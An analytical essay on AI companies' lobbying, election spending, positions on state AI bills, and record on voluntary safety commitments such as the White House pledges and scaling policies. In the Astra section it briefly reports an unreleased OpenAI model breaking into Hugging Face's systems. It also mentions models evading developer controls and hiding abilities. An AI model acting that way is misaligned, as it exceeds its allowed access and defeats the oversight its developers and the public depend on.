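| Think tanks | Funds research and events | Whatever the think tank chooses to disclose |

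American lobbying reports are fairly good by international standards, but they leave out the most useful fact, which is the position a company took. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) describes Anthropic's filing for April to June, when the company spent nearly $2 million lobbying on issues that included export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards. Its lobbyists met White House officials and members of both chambers of Congress. The filing does not show whether Anthropic asked for stricter or weaker safety standards.

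Australia's federal lobbying register has long covered lobbyists for hire but not a company's own staff, so Anthropic's policy recruit in Canberra could meet officials every week without appearing on it.

Testimony is the most open channel, but only if the witness appears. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), from a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, reports that the White House intervened to spare the chief executives of Meta and Alphabet from a Senate hearing on child safety in July.

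### Who spends what

Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, still run the biggest lobbying operations among the AI companies. Issue One's figures cover federal lobbying only.

| Company | Spending, April–June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | About $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia, which makes AI chips | $1.25 million |
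| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

These six companies paid 324 lobbyists, or about three for every five members of Congress. Meta and Alphabet also lobby on social media, advertising and many other issues, so the table overstates their share of the debate over frontier models. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent another $5.9 million in the third quarter.

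Anthropic's and OpenAI's lobbying spending is growing faster. They had already spent a record $1.6 million and $1 million respectively in the first quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the American watchdog POGO, found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia together spent 23% more from July to September than in the previous quarter, and 61% more than a year earlier. POGO's total of $7.5 million is hard to reconcile with Issue One's lower figures for the previous quarter, so it is better evidence of the trend than of the amount spent. Across all clients, Washington's lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

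Some of the companies and their executives put much more into politics. In the United States, a *super PAC* is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The two main networks of AI super PACs take opposing positions on regulation. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president and investors. It belongs to a group of committees that want to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). Public First began months later as a counterweight and says it supports tighter regulation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave it $1 million.

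*Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit in that network. That is about 11 times what the company spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the group from spending the money on elections. This condition may limit election spending less than it seems to, because a group with several donors can spend the others' money on elections and Anthropic's on everything else.

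The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, 42% of it supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a New York legislator who had written the state's RAISE Act on AI safety, was running for Congress. Leading the Future attacked him, groups close to Anthropic supported him, and he lost in June. Nobody can show that the money caused his defeat, and Bores thinks it mainly drew attention to AI. But a legislator considering an AI bill in another state will have noticed what happened to him, and may drop the bill even if no lobbyist gets in touch.

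The committees were more cautious after that. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, and the observers he interviewed thought the industry had realised how unpopular it was. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's investigation, adds that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

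*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans AI super PACs backed lost in November. Public First called the result "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. But Republicans lost control of both houses of Congress in the same election, so these candidates' defeats are weak evidence about AI.

### What the companies said about three state bills

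California and New York offer a better test than speeches do, because the companies had to respond to actual clauses.

| Bill | OpenAI | Anthropic | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Opposed it and asked for federal rules instead | Offered support if legislators amended it, then judged that its benefits probably outweighed its costs | The governor vetoed it |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European schemes | Endorsed it | Became law in September 2025 |
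| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Welcomed the final version | Criticised an earlier version and welcomed the final one | Became law in December 2025, after the governor secured changes |

Anthropic's main request on SB 1047 was to reduce the state's power to act against a developer before any harm occurred. Legislators largely agreed. The change was defensible, since officials in 2024 knew little about which precautions worked and might have enforced the wrong ones. But it is odd for a company that fears irreparable catastrophes to prefer that the state wait until harm occurs to act.

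SB 53 was milder. It makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic already published a framework, so it gave up little by endorsing the bill, although the law makes it harder for the company to withdraw the framework later. OpenAI wanted developers to count as compliant if they had joined the European Union's code of practice or signed a safety agreement with a federal agency. It got a narrower concession, which lets California accept a federal standard for reporting incidents. Chamber of Progress, a trade group with Google among its backers, criticised the bill, so Google could benefit from the opposition without leading it.

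The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of severe harm. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, complained that the bill was too broad and could impose large fines for technical violations. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated a version much closer to California's law. It dropped the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Both companies welcomed the result.

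Curi (2026), in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*, reports that OpenAI successfully influenced both the California and New York laws. It now has more people to do this work, because in September 2026 it announced three hires for state policy:

- Jessica Schumer, who ran Amazon's public policy work in New York and served in the Obama administration, will cover the Northeast. Her father leads the Senate's Democrats.
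- Caulder Harvill-Childs, who came from Meta and once worked for the Republican speaker of Georgia's House, will cover the Southeast.
- Thomas MacLellan, who has worked for several security companies and the National Governors Association, will handle state cyber defence.

OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, uses the term "reverse federalism" for a strategy in which large states adopt similar rules that become a national standard in practice while Congress does nothing. This could spread good rules quickly. It could also mean that no other state attempts anything stricter than the mildest version a big state has passed. New York's bill did become weaker as it became more like California's.

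If its president's donations count, OpenAI does poorly on the consistency test, which compares what companies praise in public with what they ask for elsewhere. While the company was helping states write AI laws, its president was funding a network that attacked someone who wrote one. OpenAI can fairly reply that an executive may spend his own money as he likes. But if a company's leaders can personally fund opposition to such laws, the company's own record will look more consistent than its influence is.

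### Anthropic's leaked draft

By June 2026, Anthropic had publicly told federal lawmakers not to block state AI regulations unless Congress passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). In October Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to legislators.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026) summarises Politico's findings about the bill. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, but developers could pay them as long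 as the payment didn't depend on the results. The bill would override some state laws.

The word "imminent" could matter a great deal. Suppose evaluators think a model has a 2% chance over the next two years of helping someone start an epidemic that kills a million people. That is 20,000 expected deaths, yet a developer's lawyers could argue that no harm is imminent. The payment rule also has a weakness, because an evaluator who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient this year.

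Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. He argues that the draft might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are today, presumably because a statute that lists the grounds for blocking a model can imply that there are no others. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that some safety advocates were "viscerally angry" and that Anthropic said it would revise the text. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, writes that a company with a reputation for promoting safety was on the defensive.

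Anthropic said in its defence that the draft put into legal language a policy framework it had promoted openly since June. On state laws, the draft broadly fits the company's public position, since Anthropic had always been willing to accept a federal law in their place. The disagreement is over whether this federal law was "rigorous", and it is hard to see how it was rigorous on the power to block models.

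EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that Amodei added in December that some congressional offices had asked for legislative language, that his team had gone beyond its task, and that he had not read the text himself. If that is true, this looks more like decoupling than deceit, but legislators received the weaker text either way.

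Anthropic arguably failed the consistency test here, but outsiders could apply the test only because somebody leaked the draft. A rival that asked for less in private would look better if its documents never leaked.

### The dispute over slowing down

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and other industry leaders joined in. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither President Trump nor Congress was rushing to act.

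Amodei (2026) proposed federal legislation with five parts in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. The legislation would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors, and would slow the most advanced development more generally. He still opposes a complete pause because he thinks it is infeasible and fears that authoritarian states would build the technology first.

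AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a summary of reporting by Axios, describes one speed limit as a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a new model to help build the next one. Amodei also suggested the government should be able to block training or releases, a much broader power than the one in his company's October draft. OpenAI's leaders said developers should prove their safety measures before building smarter systems.

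The wait would set a leading company back less than one might expect. Suppose company A builds a model that triggers the rule in January, and company B builds one in May. With a 90-day wait, A can use its model for research from April and B from August, so A is still four months ahead. Both lose time against developers the law doesn't cover, and both may lose revenue. But neither loses ground to the other, so support for an equal wait is only moderate evidence that a company is willing to make sacrifices. Waiting alone would be stronger evidence, because the company's rivals would gain three months on it.

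David Sacks, who was President Trump's "AI czar" and still advises him, called the November plan "regulatory capture". The economic argument for that charge is sound. Audits and evaluators that cost $50 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue from a company that earns $50 billion, but half from one that earns $100 million. James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, told Earle that companies benefit from regulation "because it hinders your competitors". The argument is much weaker if the law exempts small companies, as SB 53 does by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Amodei's plan is an outline and doesn't settle the details that would determine whether it protects large companies.

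Sacks prefers product liability, under which companies pay for the damage their products do, to a system of government approvals. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that he has also told developers to slow down if they want to, and to stop asking for anything in return. Liability is a good answer to many ordinary harms, but it can't do much about a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. His challenge to slow down voluntarily is harder to dismiss. Developers can reply that a careful company that slows down alone may lose the lead to a careless one, but that doesn't excuse them from precautions that would reduce their lead only slightly.

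A joint slowdown carries its own legal risk. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slower development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. To customers, a joint slowdown looks rather like a cartel, since companies that agree to produce less can usually charge more. American antitrust law generally lets competitors petition the government together, even for rules that would benefit them, but it doesn't protect a private deal to hold back products. Asking for a law is therefore safer than making an agreement, and it leaves the decision to officials the public can vote out. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

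### Sincere or self-interested?

The warnings have hurt AI companies politically in Washington, which is evidence that they are sincere. Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), that concern about AI was "becoming a panic". Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, found that lawmakers and officials were treating AI leaders as a political liability. Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, but he kept making them. The employees' letter is stronger evidence. Many of its signers probably own shares in companies that would grow more slowly if the signers got their way, and few of the 1,100 gain any publicity from signing.

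The argument that AI companies act out of self-interest relies more on what happened to the wording of bills. In 2024, Anthropic sought to limit government action before harm occurs, and in 2026 its own draft set a high bar for such action. OpenAI asked California to accept other governments' schemes in place of the state's own. A cynic can accept that these companies are sincere about the danger and still think they tend to favor profit when it conflicts with safety in a particular clause.

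| Question | If safety comes first | If advantage comes first | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are private requests as strict as public ones? | Yes | No, they are weaker | Anthropic's draft was weaker than its chief executive's later proposals |
| Do companies accept burdens their rivals don't share? | Often | Only if the burden is small | Anthropic has begun admitting embedded evaluators on its own initiative |
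| Do they keep asking when it is unpopular? | Yes | They soon stop | Amodei kept asking through November |
| Do they support legislators who regulate them? | Yes | They oppose them | Groups close to Anthropic supported Bores; a network that OpenAI's president funds opposed him |

Amodei's strategy makes the two explanations harder to separate. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company shows that careful development is possible and its competitors copy it. He thinks this works better if the careful company is in the lead, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. On this view, nearly anything that helps Anthropic commercially can count as helping safety. He says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead. Those occasions are better evidence than the theory, provided outsiders can check what it gave up.

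Supporting regulation also costs a company little when the regulation is unlikely to pass. Suppose a law would cost a company $2 billion, and the company's endorsement raises the chance of the law passing from 5% to 6%. The endorsement costs the company $20 million in expectation, which is less than Anthropic has given to Public First Action. If Congress becomes friendlier and the same endorsement raises the chance from 40% to 50%, it costs $200 million. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects Democrats to be more willing to pass a bill when they take control of Congress in January 2027, though the White House may resist. The companies' requests at that point will be better evidence of their motives than anything they said in 2026.

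The most plausible reading for now is that many people at these companies sincerely fear the technology, but their employers' policy work still tends to favour the companies' interests. Hussain and Moriarty complain that competition pushes companies to argue for profitable policies, which can happen even when everyone involved is sincere. A lobbyist who believes in the cause may still give extra weight to the company's objections to a clause.

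### How capture works

Sacks used "regulatory capture" for rules that companies want, but researchers use the term more broadly. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about industry influence in the United States. The experts worried mainly that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily. Agenda-setting came up as a channel of influence in 15 of the 17 interviews, advocacy in 13, the capture of academic research in ten and the management of information in nine. The sample is small, and the study reports experts' beliefs rather than measured effects, but it is still a useful guide to where to look for industry influence.

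AI companies can help set the policy agenda, meaning which problems legislators discuss at all. When the heads of the largest developers warn about self-improving AI, journalists and senators discuss it. That may well be the right subject, but it leaves less time for copyright or electricity prices, where the companies' interests conflict more obviously with other people's.

Companies also supply information that nobody else has. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a tree-like creature who takes a day to say hello. A slow and understaffed legislature will be grateful for a finished draft, as the offices that asked Anthropic for legislative language presumably were. Even if its staff change half the clauses, they start from the company's draft, including definitions that few people will think to question.

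*Revolving doors*, the movement of people between government and industry, work more gradually. OpenAI's new hires from government know how officials think and whom to call. This isn't improper, and their experience may help them give the company better advice. But officials who hope for such a job have a reason to stay on good terms with the company, and because industry pays more, more people leave government for industry than move the other way.

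Advocacy is the most visible way AI companies influence policy and the easiest to overrate. A lobbyist who changes one definition may achieve more than a committee that spends $20 million on an election.

Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks "capture" is the wrong word because big companies are writing the rules from the start and have no independent regulator to capture. He has a point about Anthropic's draft. But the companies can also benefit from having no rules. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe the White House's programme for frontier developers as voluntary self-policing, and Issue One notes that the heads of Meta and Nvidia sit on the president's AI advisory council. By the broader definition, Sacks's label fits that arrangement at least as well as it fits Amodei's plan. The capture isn't complete,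 though, since the Federal Trade Commission, America's consumer protection agency, has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security incidents.

### Could companies stay out of it?

Keeping companies away from lawmaking to prevent capture would leave governments knowing even less about the technology. Australia's cyberintelligence agency already relies partly on voluntary conversations with developers. A developer that refused to talk would avoid capture at the expense of the people the agency is trying to protect. Its silence would also favour whichever companies kept talking.

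This is a good argument for giving officials information, but a much weaker one for the other things companies call policy engagement. Legislators need a developer to tell them whether a test can detect that a model is hiding its abilities. They don't need its opinion on whether the government should act at 50 deaths or at five, because that isn't a technical question and a developer is no better qualified to answer it than a nurse or a bus driver. They also don't need its opinion on who should win a primary in New York.

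Developers could answer most of the objection by publishing what they give to legislators. If Anthropic had posted its draft the day it began circulating it, critics could have pointed out the problem with "imminent" before any office had relied on the text. The company would have lost some bargaining room, and offices that want confidential advice might have gone elsewhere. Governments could remove that disadvantage by requiring every company to disclose the amendments it asks for, perhaps within a month, with an exception for details that would help an attacker.

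Disclosure helps only if someone outside the companies can understand the amendments, so Wei and colleagues recommended more technical expertise in government and independent funding for people who study AI. Australia's safety institute is still small, so for some time officials there will have to trust much of what the companies tell them.

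## Have AI companies kept their voluntary safety promises?

A government that can't test frontier models itself has to rely partly on what developers say. Since 2023, the largest developers have made enough promises to governments and the public for outsiders to check how reliably they keep them.

### What the companies promised

| Promise | Date | Who made it | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
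| White House commitments | July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Eight commitments on product safety, security and public trust |
| The same, with a small change | September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | As above |
| The same | July 2024 | Apple | As above |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu (now Z.ai) | A published safety framework, with limits on acceptable risk |
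| Safety frameworks | From September 2023 | Anthropic, followed by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others | Whatever each company wrote |

The companies that signed the White House commitments said they would follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the July version applied to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Under a strict reading, a company that stayed just behind its rivals could keep releasing models without the commitments applying to any of them. For the September signers, the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the company's own best.

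The Seoul commitments went further because companies promised not to build or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below a set limit. Each company would decide which risks were intolerable and publish a framework before the next summit in February 2025. Since the companies chose their own limits, a company that tolerated high risks had promised very little.

A safety framework usually consists of if-then rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets two levels for hacking ability. A model reaches the High level if it can automate attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, and OpenAI must then have strong safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, and OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified adequate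 safeguards. A group of senior staff recommends what to do, but the company's leaders can overrule them.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues made the most thorough check of the White House commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 smaller ones, each copied word for word from the text, and asked whether each of the 16 signers had met them, for a total of 480 yes-or-no decisions. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024 and ignored leaks and press reports. They searched for this material by hand and with an AI search tool. Two team members scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 (about 76%), and the whole team settled the rest.

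The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30 items, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | What it asked companies to do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking | Mark AI-made audio and images so that people can recognise them | 92% |
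| Public reporting | Publish models' abilities, limits and safety tests | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | Study harms such as bias, and protect privacy and children | 55% |
| Information sharing | Tell governments and other companies about dangers | 53% |
| Red-teaming | Attack their own models in tests, with outside experts, to find dangers | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support work on problems such as cancer, and educate workers and citizens | 35% |
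| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who find faults | 34% |
| Security of model weights | Prevent theft or leaks of unreleased models | 23% |

The watermarking score overstates how well the companies did, because half of them made no audio or images and passed automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 84%, still the best result in the table. Without the four watermarking items, the average company's overall score falls from 53% to about 47%.

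The score for weight security may also be too high. It includes full marks for Palantir on all three items, but the study's text gives the company zero, which would lower the average to 17%. Either way, it is the worst result. According to the text, eleven companies had published nothing that earned a point. Weight security matters because a stolen model would come without whatever safeguards its developer had placed around it.

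The scoring was also generous because some promises were so vague that Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even when the company was also doing the opposite. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

The seven original signers averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish their evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect this gap arose because the original signers' businesses already fitted the commitments better. If so, high scores partly reflect companies promising to do what they were already doing. King and Lenox's comparison of members and non-members in the chemical industry would be hard to repeat for AI, because almost every large American developer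 signed.

### When silence counts as failure

The study's main limitation is that it measures disclosure. A company got a point if its own documents showed it had kept a promise, and nothing if they didn't. But only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, was a promise to publish anything.

A company that keeps 24 of the 30 promises but documents only half of them would score 40%, while one that keeps 15 and documents them all would score 50%. The scoring can also be too generous, since a company earns a point for a policy that restricts access to its model weights even if its engineers share passwords.

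Companies may have stayed silent on some items for security reasons, but Wang and colleagues note that at least one company documented each of the security items, so the others could probably have said more without much risk. They also think it is reasonable to expect public evidence for such public promises. That standard is fair for future commitments, and they recommend that signers publish a report within about six months on what they did and what they changed. It is less fair to companies that signed in 2023, when nobody had asked for such a report.

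The results are therefore better evidence of what the public can confirm than of what companies did. They still reflect badly on the companies' transparency, because more than a year after most of the companies signed, an outsider with hundreds of documents could confirm only about half of what they had promised.

### Newer scorecards

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June and sent the nine companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades in each area, then averaged the six areas to get an overall grade. The table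 shows the overall grades, with scores out of 4.3, and the grades for three of the areas.

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | B− |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C− | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D− | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | F | D |
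| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D− |

"Existential safety" means preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. Every company did better at sharing information than at this, which may be because sharing information is easier.

OpenAI's 83% from Wang and colleagues is consistent with its C from the institute, because Wang and colleagues checked whether OpenAI had documented some action on each promise, while the institute's experts judged whether its practices were good enough. The index mainly measures things other than whether companies kept their promises. For example, one indicator is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be made safe, which none of these companies had promised to do. A low grade can therefore reflect either a broken promise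 or something the company never promised. The institute also has to assume that official reports are truthful, which was the main weakness of the earlier study.

The institute's specific findings are more useful here than its grades. Mistral and Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments, but by June 2026, 16 months after the deadline, neither had published a safety framework. This is about as clear as a breach of a voluntary promise can be, because anyone can check whether a framework has been published. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to weaken before governments had built a lasting replacement.

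In *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) of George Washington University tried to compare companies' principles with their chatbots. They searched the websites of OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, counted words such as "fair" and "accountable" in three companies' technical reports, and asked the four chatbots how their makers had trained them to respect users' rights and democratic values. The counted words made up 391 of the reports' roughly 97,900 words, or 0.4%. (The study and George Washington University's *Researchers Find Major Gaps Between AI Company Rhetoric and Responsible AI Reality* (2025) both give 0.004%, a decimal-point error.) Nearly half of the 391 were "safe" or "safety".

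The study's method can't show as much as its title suggests. Technical reports are meant to describe engineering, so it is unsurprising that they contain few ethical words. A chatbot's account of its own training is also unreliable, since it may simply be a plausible answer. According to the university's press release, the bots' vague replies suggest that the principles weren't part of their training, but a very carefully trained model could give the same replies. The most useful finding was that none of the four companies' websites named anyone, at staff, management or board level, who was responsible if the company's chatbot behaved badly.

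### Promises that became expensive

Scorecards usually give a promise that costs a company nothing the same weight as one that is very expensive to keep. A company's behaviour when a promise gets in the way of a product is more informative, because a company that isn't committed to the promise is less likely to keep it then.

Google and the other companies that signed the White House commitments promised to publish reports on significant new models, including "the safety evaluations conducted". Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but did not publish its model card, a short document on the model's tests and limits, until 16 April. Google said that the release was experimental and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring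 them.

Google's explanation is weak because the public could already use the model, and calling it experimental didn't make it less capable. Nobody has shown that the three-week delay hurt anyone, but a safety report is most useful before a release, when a critic who spots a problem can still ask the company to wait. Letting companies decide which releases count would let them choose when the promise applies.

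In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The team responsible for this work broke up in May 2024 after both its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* reported that the team never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI said it was spreading the work across its other research groups.

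It is hard to prove that OpenAI broke this promise, because the four years run until July 2027 and the company never published how much computing power it had secured or how much safety research used. The promise also covered only computing power secured "to date", meaning by mid-2023. OpenAI has expanded so much since then that the promised amount would now be a small part of its budget. It could probably still meet the literal terms easily, but the researchers needed the machines in 2024, when they were scarce.

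Anthropic made its most famous promise, to pause training if necessary, in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels and set the safeguards each level required. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy as requiring the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, says the commitment also covered deployment.

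The policy came close to constraining the company in May 2025. In its public log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) recorded "a minor revision" on 14 May to a footnote about the third level's security standard. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the threats it covered. After the revision, it excluded all sophisticated insiders. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. The revision may have been sensible, since few companies can stop a skilled and trusted employee from stealing, but its timing makes it look as though Anthropic weakened the standard to make it easier to meet.

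In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and removed the commitment to pause. It cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. The new version added detailed safety goals, regular reports on the risks of all the company's deployed models, and outside review of some of those reports. Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, but it would have had that freedom without the policy.

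The blogger thezvi, who follows Anthropic closely, reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many well-informed outsiders thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some no longer gave any weight to such promises from any developer. One of the Future of Life Institute's experts thought the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

### A promise kept at a cost

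OpenAI had made a similar written promise and partly acted on it in August 2026. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the Critical level for hacking. It paused any work on Astra that didn't meet new security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of such concerns.

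When OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) appeared on 18 August, the pause had stopped one kind of training on the company's latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote that tighter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring system used computing power equal to roughly a fifth of what the monitored models used. The large run restarted on 28 August (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026), and the company released Astra on 3 September (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

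The framework may not deserve all the credit for the two-week pause. The pause followed an incident in which another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so OpenAI might have paused to repair its security even without a framework. Some Astra training also continued under the stricter controls, although the framework required a halt until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. It was up to OpenAI to judge whether those controls already satisfied the rule. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of the 2025 text, had complained that the framework didn't specify how certain the company must be that its safeguards worked. Astra was available to the public less than four weeks after the first announcement.

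Still, the framework seems to have changed OpenAI's behavior. The company drew attention to a danger in its own product and delayed parts of a valuable release, at its own expense, while competitors kept working. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that Anthropic said the same month that its most capable models needed no pause if the safeguards in its report were followed. Rating Astra only High would have been cheaper for OpenAI, which suggests that the company cared about more than appearances.

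Anthropic has defended a different kind of promise, one that limits what customers may do with its models. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use because it was worried about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract as a result. When journalists later asked Amodei about the models' possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he didn't know how the system had been used, but maintained that the use hadn't crossed the company's red lines. A developer may defend a limit in negotiations and still be unable to see whether the customer follows it.

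### Is an open revision a breach?

Anthropic calls its safety policy a "living document" and publishes each change. But a promise that a company can cancel at any time is hard to distinguish from a plan. Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that "he that is bound to himself only is not bound", making the same point about sovereigns.

Forbidding revisions would be worse, though. In 2023 nobody knew which safety tests would work, and a company that could never correct its framework would either keep following bad rules or write rules too vague to need correcting. Some revisions do seem to reflect learning. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. It then lengthened the gap between tests from three months to six, saying that rushed tests were poor ones. The change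 made its commitment easier to meet, but the company gave a reason based on test quality and had volunteered lapses that outsiders would have struggled to discover.

When a company revises a safety promise, outsiders can ask whether it did so because it learned something new about the danger or because the promise was burdensome to keep. They can also ask whether the company changed the rule before it knew which product the rule would restrict, and whether the new rule protects the same people from the same danger. A company that wanted to avoid suspicion could apply a looser rule only to models it hadn't yet begun to train.

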